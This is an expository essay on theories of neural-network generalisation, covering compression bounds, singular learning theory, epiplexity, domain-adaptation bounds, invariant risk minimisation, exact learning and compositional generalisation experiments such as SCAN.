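Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits all its training data, including the noise, and still predicts well. Wilson argues that this can be explained and that it also happens in models other than neural networks. Wilson gives the example of a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. When the data points lie along a straight line, the fitted polynomial follows the line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the points are random, it uses the higher powers to pass through every one. VC dimension reflects all the functions the polynomial can represent, but its predictions depend on which of them the penalty favors. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, which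 found that in some simple models the fitted function combines a simple part that predicts well with a spiky part that passes through the noisy points and does little harm elsewhere.

This preference can also produce a useful bound. Researchers train a network, compress it, and use the compressed file's size as the rule's length in Wilson's formula. The related PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a random draw from a range of good parameter settings, so they don't have to count the bits needed to single out one setting.

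Compression bounds can distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must in effect store them, which takes about 166,000 bits for almost any set of labels. Wilson's formula then gives an error bound above 100%. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network with millions of parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, had an error of at most 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. As a rough guide, a network that fitted all 50,000 photographs would have to be compressed to about 4,000 bits for Wilson's formula to give the same bound. Researchers have since obtained informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

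Sterkenburg and colleagues think this still leaves a gap. The older theorems hold without assuming that the world is simple. The newer accounts favour individual rules that count as simple, but a rule that is short in one language may be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting an individual rule's simplicity to good prediction. They grant that compression bounds come close, but these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which depends on the data.

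The 16.6% bound is still valid despite this objection, because such a bound holds for any code fixed in advance. But it applies to a network that has already been trained, and doesn't explain why training should be expected to produce a compressible one.

Wilson's partial answer is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise may vastly outnumber those that don't. In a 2022 study that Wilson cites, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Richard Sutton claims that nothing in the algorithms causes them to generalise well. The result suggests that he may be partly right about gradient descent, which seems not to be essential, but wrong about the networks, which appear to be biased towards solutions that generalise. Wilson considers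 it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

A compressible network need not contain any concepts, since it might rely on a modest number of shortcuts. Wilson thinks representation learning, which is closer to abstraction, is what really sets neural networks apart. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels. A network that learns to predict the angle can develop an internal code in which the two photographs are close together, and it can then recognise a turn of 60 degrees after training only on quite different angles. Neural networks are relatively efficient at learning such codes, and Wilson says it is "not entirely clear why". So no theorem guarantees abstractions, as the second premise states. Theorists can now explain a fair amount about why networks generalise to similar data, but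 much less about why they form the internal codes they do.

### Looking for a better vocabulary

The second premise can also be read to mean that error rates and parameter counts are the wrong terms for explaining intelligence, however good the bounds become. Several research programmes are trying to develop better terms.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which describes a trained network by the shape of the loss around it. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of nearby parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε shrinks. This volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If the data pin down every one of d parameters, λ is d/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters, u and v, and the loss (u +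 v)². Increasing u and decreasing v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the low-loss region is a long strip instead of a small disc, and λ is 1/2 instead of 1. A low λ therefore means that the parameters can vary a lot with little effect on the network's behaviour.

*Patterning* (2026) explains that λ determines which of two equally accurate solutions a Bayesian learner prefers. Such a learner weighs all parameter settings by how well they account for the data. With n examples, lowering λ by 1 makes a solution roughly n times as probable. This is a proved sense in which learning favours simplicity, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to gradient descent. Researchers have seen estimates of λ jump during training as new internal structure forms, though mostly in fairly small networks.

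Ji and colleagues compared the geometry with a known mechanism in a larger model, Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Its developers released 154 snapshots from different stages of training, and the researchers studied how it learns to close nested brackets. They identified a five-stage mechanism by altering the outputs of the model's parts and checking the effect on its predictions. They then measured how steeply the loss rises around the parameters of each of the model's 144 components. Between snapshots, changes in this steepness correlated with changes in how much the components mattered (median correlation 0.51), but largely because of a trend that the whole model shared.

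That is encouraging but far from a theory of concepts. Ji and colleagues knew which quantities to look for, such as how deeply the brackets are nested, because the task has a known algorithm. They acknowledge that geometry alone cannot identify the computation behind a change. Measuring only λ might show that a model had learned something, but not whether it was a concept or a shortcut.

Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict how networks change during training. Some of the results they collect concern how internal features form. In one experiment, a network with 200 units learns to imitate a small "teacher" network that combines three features, and the researchers multiply the learner's output by a fixed number. When this number is 0.1, the units grow and turn towards the teacher's features, but when it is 30, they hardly move, although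 the loss still falls. Whether a network learns the features behind its data can therefore depend on a single scaling factor, and theory explains why. Theorists can also show that networks simple enough to solve exactly learn the strongest patterns in their data first.

These results predict what networks learn, but only for very simple networks and data. Simon and colleagues expect that extending them to large language models will take considerable time. Their open problems include how to define the features that networks learn and whether training minimises any measure of complexity. They hope for solutions within the next decade. Until somebody defines a feature precisely, the theory can't predict which concepts a language model will form.

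Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the data instead. They use two-part description length, with programs as the rules, and allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. If P* is the program with the smallest expected total for data X, then

S_T(X) = |P*|, and H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))]

S_T is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with this computing budget can extract. H_T is the part that looks random to such a learner. Because of the time limit, data produced by a short program can still look random. A pseudorandom number generator has a short program, but no fast program can predict its output without the secret starting number. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has almost no epiplexity and nearly the maximum apparent randomness.

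This approach comes closest of the three to explaining why a learner would need concepts. In Conway's Game of Life, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule, and patterns such as "gliders" travel across the grid. A computer with plenty of time can predict a distant future without the concept of a glider, by applying the rule over and over. A computer with less time can make better predictions if its program also recognises gliders and includes rules for what happens when they collide, but that program is longer. Finzi and colleagues define this kind of emergence formally but have not proved that the Game of Life meets the definition.

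Finzi and colleagues have experimental evidence from a similar system in one dimension. As they increased the computing power, the estimated epiplexity rose at first, then fell abruptly beyond a threshold, probably because the model could now simulate the rule step by step. In such a system, extra computing power makes some concepts unnecessary. For natural data and realistic amounts of computing power, however, they expect more computing to reveal more structure.

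Epiplexity can also help predict which data will be useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final board position and one with the final position first. The board-first format was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, presumably because the model had to work out how the position could have arisen. After further training on two new tasks, the models did equally well at chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly better at judging which side had the advantage.

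Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, but not what that structure is. A thousand bits about gliders count the same as a thousand bits about chess openings. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to its next task, and that epiplexity is not a complete theory of learning.

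## What can be proved about data unlike the training data

A guarantee for a learner trained on kitchen pictures covers only new kitchen pictures. No theorem can extend it to garage pictures without further assumptions, because people could label the garage pictures in any way without changing the kitchen pictures. Researchers therefore assume that the two distributions have something in common and prove what follows. The strength of that assumption matters for the second premise, that theory neither explains nor guarantees abstraction, because a theorem that assumes a shared abstraction cannot explain where the abstraction comes from.

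### A bound that links two distributions

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the distribution of the labelled training data the source, S, and the distribution that the learner must then handle the target, T. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the error rates of a rule h on each, and H for the set of rules the learner can choose from. Every rule in H then satisfies

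ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of source examples and some fraction of target examples. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target error rates of h*, the rule in H with the lowest combined error.

The bound follows from three facts. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong. The rate at which h and h* disagree differs between the target and the source by at most half of d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

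Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of kitchen pictures, the divergence between kitchen and garage pictures is 0.3, and the best single rule for both has error rates that add up to 5%. Then the network misclassifies at most 2% + 15% + 5% = 22% of garage pictures, where the 15% is half the divergence.

We can estimate the first two terms without target labels. Labelled kitchen pictures give the source error. For the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and treat the distributions as far apart if it succeeds easily. But unlabelled target data can't determine λ, as one of their examples, a spam filter, helps to show. Suppose a gardening newsletter makes up 10% of everybody's mail, and the users who trained the filter marked it as spam. If a new user loves the newsletter, any single rule must be wrong about it for either the original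 users or the new one, so λ is at least 10%. The unlabelled mail would look the same if the new user hated the newsletter. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to measure λ accurately would have no need to adapt a rule from elsewhere.

A high bound also doesn't predict failure. The 22% in the example is only an upper limit, so the network might be wrong about just 2% of garage pictures. The bound is often very high because d depends on the worst pair of rules in H, which may be unrelated to the rule the network learned. If H includes lookup tables and no picture occurs in both places, half of d is 1, so the bound is at least 100% and excludes no error rate, even if the network learned exactly the right rule.

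Ben-David and colleagues found something similar when they tested their theory on Amazon reviews. They trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the estimated distance between source and target alone made the bound useless, and they did not treat the bound as a forecast of the error. It was still useful for judging what would help, since training on more distant kinds of product led to more errors.

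The theorem is most useful when λ is small, which means that one rule works well on both the source and the target. Assuming this comes close to assuming that a suitable abstraction exists. Even then, a learner can find a rule that works only on the source, and the bound limits that rule's error on the target only if the divergence is small too.

### Relations that stay the same

Another approach uses training data from several environments and looks for relations that hold in all of them. Suppose 95% of kitchen pictures with a box show one object inside another, but only 80% of garage pictures with a box do. A learner that uses the box to predict "inside" needs a different probability for each environment. It could use the same rule in both if it relied on whether one object encloses another, because then the answer is always "inside". The hope is that relations that hold across the training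 environments reflect causes and will hold in new environments too.

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2019 and called it invariant risk minimisation, or IRM. The first part of a network, Φ, computes features of the input, and a final step, β, turns them into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the expected loss in environment e. The method looks for the Φ and β that

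minimise the average of Rᵉ(Φ, β) over all training environments e,

provided that β is the best possible final step for Φ in every e

The condition rules out the box feature because the best odds for it differ between kitchens and garages. The exact condition is hard to enforce, so in practice researchers penalize departures from it.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that the method has serious weaknesses, even in a simple model. The model has "invariant" features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and "environmental" features, whose relation to the label varies. The learner gets unlimited data from each environment. If its observations are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right predictor exactly when there are more environments than environmental features. For example, if the background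 and lighting of a picture amount to 1,000 features, the learner needs 1,001 environments. With fewer, IRM's solution relies on environmental features, because the learner can combine them so that their relation to the label looks the same in every environment it has seen. Some predictors that use only environmental features achieve a lower training loss than the right one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than researchers have environments.

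In the non-linear case, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and looks almost perfect on the training environments. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives nearly the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor. If the environmental features' correlation with the label is reversed there, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that the objective permits a bad solution, but experiments are needed to show whether training would find it.

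### How specialised methods compare with plain training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the classic comparison of IRM and seven other specialised methods with plain training, which pools all the data and lowers the average loss. The study trained 45,900 networks and used a test suite called DomainBed, which had seven collections of images. In one test, networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches.

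When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose each method's settings using data held back from the training environments, plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen kind of image. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, and IRM 66.0%. The researchers also tried two other ways of choosing the settings, and no method beat plain training's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three. They suspected that plain training did so well because of larger networks, careful tuning and randomly altered training images.

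In one of the seven collections, which consists of coloured digits, the link between colour and label changes from one environment to another. IRM was designed for this kind of problem, but it scored 51.8%, against 52.0% for plain training. When the researchers chose the settings using labelled examples from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. So IRM could find the stable relation, but the researchers needed target labels to recognise when it had done so. Measuring λ would also require target labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that each method relies on a different thing staying the same, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

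Those results are from 2020, but newer work has found much the same, with some exceptions. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (October 2025) still called the strength of plain training a persistent puzzle. It cites a 2025 study in which a better-tuned version of plain training beat all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combined, for example, video with sound. They call the overall gains from specialised methods marginal. When the task was to judge the sentiment of a recording, the best method scored 66.6% and plain training 65.6%.

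"Marginal" seems too harsh a word for the gain on another of their tasks, diagnosing faults in motors, where the best method scored 78.2% and plain training scored 69.9%. Still, networks trained directly on the target condition scored 99.9%, and one method that did very well on kitchen videos came last on motors. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) found IRM within half a point of plain training on three DomainBed collections, and reported improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points from a new causal method. It seems that searching for stable relations can help, but nobody has a version that helps reliably across different kinds of data.

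Very large models often do much better on tests meant to use images unlike their training data, though perhaps not because they generalise better. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this success is often an "illusion", because the training data already included those kinds of image. The scores are therefore poor evidence of abstraction.

### Carrying a mechanism to a new setting

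Sometimes the process behind the answer stays the same between the source and the target, but no relation between the inputs and the answer does. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with three digits, X₁, X₂ and X₃. In the source, the answer is the last digit of X₁ − X₂, with an occasional random error. In the target, X₃ replaces X₁. No set of inputs predicts the answer in the same way in both places, so a method that looks for stable predictions finds none. But a learner that knows which inputs matter in each place, and that the operation is the same, can reuse a concept in the usual sense, by learning subtraction from the source and applying it to the target without any target examples.

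Researchers say such knowledge is transportable. If the learner doesn't know which inputs matter, it can build a predictor for each possibility and test them all on a few target examples. With three inputs, there are at most 98 candidates. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also prove guarantees for targets that combine several source operations in a new way, if the shortest suitable combination isn't too long.

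In one experiment, the source data included operations on digits such as minimum, maximum and remainder. The target task was to compute greatest common divisors by Euclid's method, which no single source operation does. After about 20 worked examples, a program that searched through combinations of the source operations predicted almost as well as one that was given the right combination from the start. A learner that used only target data was still somewhat worse after 1,000 examples. In another experiment, the last step of the target task was a multiplication that the source data did not contain. The source data did not help, and the program correctly fell back on the target data.

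The search becomes enormous as the number of steps grows. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore built a version that uses gradient descent, but after 1,000 examples it had only about half the search program's advantage in the divisor task. Their theorems also assume that there are no hidden common causes and that every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

For the second premise, the most important assumption is that the data arrive already divided into variables such as X₁ and X₂. A camera supplies only pixels, and something must first extract the variables from them. The theorem that robust agents learn causal models makes a similar assumption, since it covers only changes to a fixed set of variables. Theory therefore explains much more about how a learner can reuse abstractions in unfamiliar settings than about how it could form them.

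### Learning a rule exactly

György and colleagues want guarantees of a much stronger kind. They call for exact learning, in which a model is right on every valid input. Count the loss as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Exact learning then means reducing the following quantity to zero:

L*(θ) = the largest expected loss on any valid input x

Being right on every input is the same as generalising perfectly to every possible distribution of inputs. The average loss under a distribution can't be higher than the loss on the worst input, and it equals that loss when the distribution consists of only the worst input. For example, a model that is wrong about one input in a trillion looks perfect in ordinary tests, but it is wrong every time if somebody asks only about that input.

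We can also prove a lower bound on the number of random examples a learner needs. Take two rules that disagree on a random input with probability p. If none of the n training examples falls where the rules disagree, both rules produce the same data, so the learner cannot tell them apart and its answer must be wrong for at least one of them. Such a sample has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. If n is less than 1/(2p), this probability is more than one half, so the learner fails with probability at least one quarter for at least one of the two rules.

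György and colleagues apply this to the comparison of two numbers. The input is 100 random bits, read as two 50-bit numbers. The answer is yes under one rule if the left number is at least as large as the right, and under the other only if it is larger. Both are simple rules that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, and both give "yes" about half the time. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which happens with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. A learner therefore needs about 2⁴⁹ (560 trillion) random examples to tell the rules apart reliably.

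Confusing the two rules barely raises the average error, though. The error rate would be 2⁻⁵⁰, so a system that answered a million random questions per second would make its first mistake after about 36 years. György and colleagues would still say that it had learned a "statistical shortcut", because its worst-case loss is 1. But most teachers would say that a pupil who made this mistake understood how to compare numbers and had missed a detail, which one example with equal numbers would correct.

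The bound also holds for every learner, including people, because it limits what can be learned from random examples. Nobody could tell from 1,000 random pairs of 50-bit numbers whether ties count as "yes". György and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut is sometimes "not the fault of a particular learner".

### The price of having no preferences

The bound has a gap, because it shows only that a learner must fail on one of the two rules. A program that always outputs the "at least" rule gets that rule right without any examples. György and colleagues close the gap for learners that have certain symmetries. For example, exchanging "yes" and "no" throughout the training data of such a learner exchanges its answers and changes nothing else. Simple neural networks trained by gradient descent usually have this symmetry, and the order of their inputs doesn't affect them either.

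Swapping the two numbers in the "at least" rule and exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the "greater than" rule. The answer becomes "no" when the right number is at least as large as the left one, and "yes" otherwise. If a learner has both symmetries and the random inputs are symmetric too, it must therefore have the same chance of failing on either rule. Unless it gets about 2⁴⁹ examples, it fails on one of them with a probability of at least one quarter, so it fails on each with at least that probability.

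Transformers take account of the order of their inputs, but an untrained transformer treats the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Swapping all the 0s and 1s makes the larger number the smaller one, just as swapping the positions of the two numbers would, so the argument still works. György and colleagues see this as a precise version of Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism of general-purpose networks. A learner with fewer preferences has to rule out more alternatives.

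The theorem is much less informative about a language model that has already trained on a large part of the internet. People don't use 0 and 1 interchangeably, or "yes" and "no", so the model's training data are not symmetric. Training on them gives the model many biases. The data also include many sentences with the phrase "at least", so if somebody states the rule in words, the model doesn't have to infer it from random pairs of numbers.

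György and colleagues also argue that gradient descent can move a model away from an exact solution. They cite a 2023 demonstration by Guy Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, and further training on examples of the same problem could destroy that solution. The usual loss rewards confident predictions on typical examples, and the parameters that minimize it are not necessarily those that give the right answer on every input.

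### Chosen examples and worked steps

A learner needs far fewer examples if they are well chosen. György and colleagues prove this for a maximum-margin learner, which separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples by the widest possible gap. For any threshold rule on d yes-or-no inputs, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough for this learner to find the rule exactly. With 100 inputs, that is at most 202 examples instead of 560 trillion. These examples work because they lie right at the boundary between "yes" and "no". For comparing numbers, they would be ties and near-ties.

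Choosing the examples is difficult because the teacher has to know both the rule and the learner. György and colleagues expect an ordinary neural network to do very badly with the same 202 examples. More powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and finding the smallest one may not be feasible.

Teaching the steps of a method can also help. György and colleagues trained a transformer on logic puzzles that required applying rules such as "if frail then grumpy" to a list of facts. They generated the puzzles in two ways, because earlier researchers had found that a network could solve one kind almost perfectly and still not generalise to the other. When the training data included the reasoning steps, the model got 100% of the familiar kind and 99.9% of the unfamiliar kind right. By the researchers' own standard, it had still failed to learn exactly. But the result is much more encouraging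 than the lower bound alone would suggest, and it comes from ordinary training on a fixed kind of puzzle.

### Whether general intelligence requires exactness

György and colleagues claim in their paper's title that exact learning is essential for general intelligence. They do not discuss the obvious objection that people are not exact. People misread long numbers and make mistakes in logic. If general capability means being able to do what people can do, it cannot require a standard that no person meets.

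A good reply is that people's slips differ from a wrong rule. Suppose that someone who knows the "at least" rule misreads 1% of all pairs at random. Their average error is far higher than that of a system that mistakenly uses "greater than", but their expected loss on any particular pair is only 1%, while the system is wrong about every tie. The person can also reduce the slips by checking again, whereas the system would repeat its mistake. So a more reasonable requirement might be a low error rate on every input rather than zero error.

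Even that standard is too strict for people, who also make systematic mistakes. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. People can notice such mistakes when somebody points them out or when they check the sum. This suggests that general intelligence requires some ability to find and correct errors, which is a weaker requirement than exact learning.

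Long chains of reasoning need very low error rates. A reasoner that gets 0.1% of its steps wrong will complete a 1,000-step deduction without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If it catches and corrects 99% of its mistakes, this rises to about 99%. Both figures hold only if mistakes are independent, which is optimistic for a system with a faulty rule. György and colleagues also argue that even rare errors are unacceptable where they could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to want exactness in some systems, but it concerns safety, and a very capable system can still be unsafe.

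Exactness would also be hard to confirm. Testing alone could show that a network compares any two 50-bit numbers correctly only if it covered all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. György and colleagues hope that better formal verification methods will make such exhaustive testing unnecessary.

### Fallible search, exact execution

A system can also get exact results from an inexact neural network by having the network propose a program or a formal proof, then using ordinary software to run the program or check the proof. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so the network's mistakes slow the system down but don't produce false theorems. AI systems that write computer-checked mathematical proofs work this way. For comparing two numbers, the program is a single line and works for numbers of any length.

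In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses has the same structure as the process that produced the data. In one example, they trained small networks to compute x² for values of x between −3 and 3, where the fit was nearly perfect. But a common type of network computes a function made of straight pieces, and beyond the training data it continues the last piece. At x = 6 it would predict about 27 instead of 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases. The same type of network can learn the absolute value of x and extend it indefinitely, because that function consists of two straight pieces.

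This is too strong as a claim about all generalisation. Networks in the DomainBed tests classified most sketches correctly without any exact rule for what a sketch of a dog looks like. Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion concerns exactness, not accuracy, but that makes it close to true by definition. Their prediction of ever-growing errors applies only to networks whose output has no upper limit and which do not rescale their internal signals. Many other networks drift towards a constant answer when inputs become very unusual.

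Rocha and colleagues also argue that the search for a rule need not be exact. They cite a system that used gradient descent to look for a logical rule, extracted the rule as a program, and discarded the network. It trained on whole numbers from 0 to 6, and the program worked for whole numbers of any size. They say an answer inherits the limits of every fitted component that helps to compute it, but not those of components that only helped to find the rule.

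This gives a mixed result for language models that write programs. If the model writes one program and people use it for every later input, the model's weaknesses no longer matter once the program is right. If the model has to translate each new question into a program or a formal statement, translation mistakes can still make the answer wrong. György and colleagues stress this problem, citing a 2025 system that translated mathematical statements into formal language correctly 76% of the time for familiar kinds of statement and 46% for unfamiliar ones. Those figures are old by the standards of the field, but the weakness is one of principle, because a proof checker cannot check whether a formal statement means what the questioner intended.

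Writing programs does not get around the lower bound either. Random pairs of numbers alone give a model no basis for choosing between "at least" and "greater than". The missing information has to come from an instruction, a well-chosen example or a preference the model already has. Rocha and colleagues believe that in all the known remedies for neural networks' failures outside their training data, people built the right structure into the system in advance. Their own example of the whole numbers fits this only partly, because people designed the logical language in which the system searched, but the system found the rule by training. A language model that writes programs also works within a language that people designed. That language can express almost any rule, and theory does not guarantee that the model will choose the right one.

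## Combining familiar parts in new ways

Someone who knows the words "jump" and "twice" can follow the command "jump twice" without having heard it before. Researchers call this compositional generalisation: handling new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. Length generalisation means handling inputs longer than any in training, as when a pupil who has practised three-digit sums adds two thirty-digit numbers. In both cases the learner leaves its training distribution, but the parts and the ways of joining them are familiar. This gives theorists more structure to reason about than the step from kitchen pictures to garage pictures does.

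### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn built a longer argument on their observation about John and the girl. In steps, it runs:

1. Human thought is systematic. People who can think one thought can also think others that arrange the same parts differently.
2. The best explanation is that mental representations have reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to how those parts fit together.
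3. Neural networks learn associations from how often things occur together. They have no such representations or processes, unless somebody uses the network to implement a system of symbols.
4. Neural networks as such therefore do not explain human thought.

In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes a dilemma for connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units. If connectionists cannot explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, but if they explain it by building structured symbols out of units, their theory is not an alternative to the older symbolic theory.

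Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences with a finite mind. They noted that people often do better with pencil and paper, which suggests that memory limits them more than their grasp of the rules does. A computer can use a longer memory tape without changing its program, but adding units to a network changes the network itself.

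Connectionists had several replies. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, denied the third step because connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers objected that if the argument ruled out systematicity in every neural network, it would also rule it out in the brain.

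Fodor and McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a network can learn to be systematic but can just as well learn to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". They said that when a network is systematic, it is by lucky accident. Several critics pointed out that a programmer can also write symbolic rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. The critics seem to be right, so neither design guarantees systematicity. Something else has to produce it, and for a neural network the obvious candidate is training. Robert Hadley proposed a suitable test in 1994, under which a network shows "strong" systematicity if it can handle "Mary loves John" when "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training.

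### The SCAN experiment

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran a test of this kind, called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" and has to write out the actions, in this case two left turns, a jump and three walks. The commands use 13 words, the answers use six actions, and a small grammar generates 20,910 commands in all. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for language. They tried 180 variants and trained each of them five times. The best variants reached these accuracies:

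| Commands kept out of training | Best average accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the random test, a network that trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. So the failure on "jump" was not due to a general inability to handle new commands.

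The difference between "turn left" and "jump" helps explain what went wrong. Turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had examples of it within longer sequences. Jumping appeared only in the answer to the one-word command. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal codes for different commands, on a scale where 1 means two codes point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about them did not carry over to "jump".

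Even the success with "turn left" was odd. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the first command would be unlikely to get wrong.

However, a one-word example is weak evidence that "jump" works like "walk". Lake and Baroni acknowledged this and added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with eight added commands and to 88.4% with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but only from many examples of what people would treat as a single rule.

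Bastings, Baroni and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation it was designed to test. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up with convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, which combined words better but still made unsystematic errors. All these results come from small networks trained only on the test's own training data, so they are evidence about that way of training and not about the large models of 2026.

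### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni later showed, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), that a different kind of training could produce the missing ability. They used an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters and no built-in symbols. They trained it on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar, instead of on a single language. In each task the network saw up to 14 worked examples and a new instruction, and training lowered the loss on its answer. Because word meanings changed from task to task, the network had to work them out from the examples and combine them, rather than memorise them. Learning how to learn in this way is called meta-learning.

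Lake and Baroni then gave the network and 25 people the same unfamiliar language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" reversed the order of the things on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, then red. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network answered correctly 82.4% of the time when the researchers sampled its answers from its own probabilities. When it always gave its most probable answer, the network from the best of ten training runs was right every time. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because the researchers had mixed such mistakes into the training answers.

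After training with a version of this meta-learning method, a transformer got 0.22% of SCAN's "jump" commands wrong, compared with 99.27% for the same design after ordinary training. A later study, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, also found that a meta-trained network could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

These results refute the third step of the systematicity argument if it means that a standard network cannot be systematic unless symbols are built into it. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that networks offer no guarantee of systematicity still stands, and the 99.27% figure, if anything, supports it. But the network became systematic because its training tasks rewarded recombination and made memorising word meanings useless, not by "lucky accident". McLaughlin's dilemma remains open, since correct answers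 do not show whether the trained network had formed something like symbols inside. That question matters for a theory of the mind, but much less for judging what AI systems can do.

However, the transformer failed on every command in SCAN's length test and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another benchmark. Lake and Baroni think this is because a new task has to resemble the practice tasks, even if its words and combinations are new. In the invented languages, where practice had included answers longer than any in the examples, the network got 77.8% of such answers right. With meta-learning, the problem of generalisation therefore shifts from new sentences to new kinds of task.

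It is unclear how much of this practice a language model gets from ordinary text. Text often introduces a name or technical term and then uses it in new sentences, which is similar practice. Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for GPT-4, or at best an open question.

### When the parts determine the whole

Theorists have also asked when recombination must succeed, and the most developed answer concerns pictures. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) assume that each picture comes from several "slots", such as one for the animal and one for the place. Every animal and every place appears in training, but some combinations do not. For example, the learner may have seen penguins only in snow and must recognise one in a desert.

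As with the garage pictures, no theorem can guarantee this without further assumptions. A 2025 theorem by Brady and a partly different team gives a condition that is enough. Write z₁, …, z_K for the contents of the slots and f for the process that produces the picture. The condition is that

f(z) = f¹(z₁) + … + f^K(z_K) + P(z)

Here each slot contributes separately, and P, a polynomial of limited degree, describes how the slots affect one another. If two processes of this form agree on the combinations in the training data, up to a relabelling of the slots, they also agree on all the new combinations. This is the largest class of processes for which anyone has proved such a result.

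A simple case shows why it works. Suppose there are only two slots and no interaction, so that each pixel is the sum of one number from the animal and one from the place. Then, pixel by pixel,

penguin in desert = penguin in snow + camel in desert − camel in snow

The three pictures on the right determine the one on the left. But if camels never appeared in snow, many different pictures of a penguin in a desert would fit the data equally well. The combinations in training have to overlap enough to separate what each part contributes, so it is not enough for each part to occur somewhere in training.

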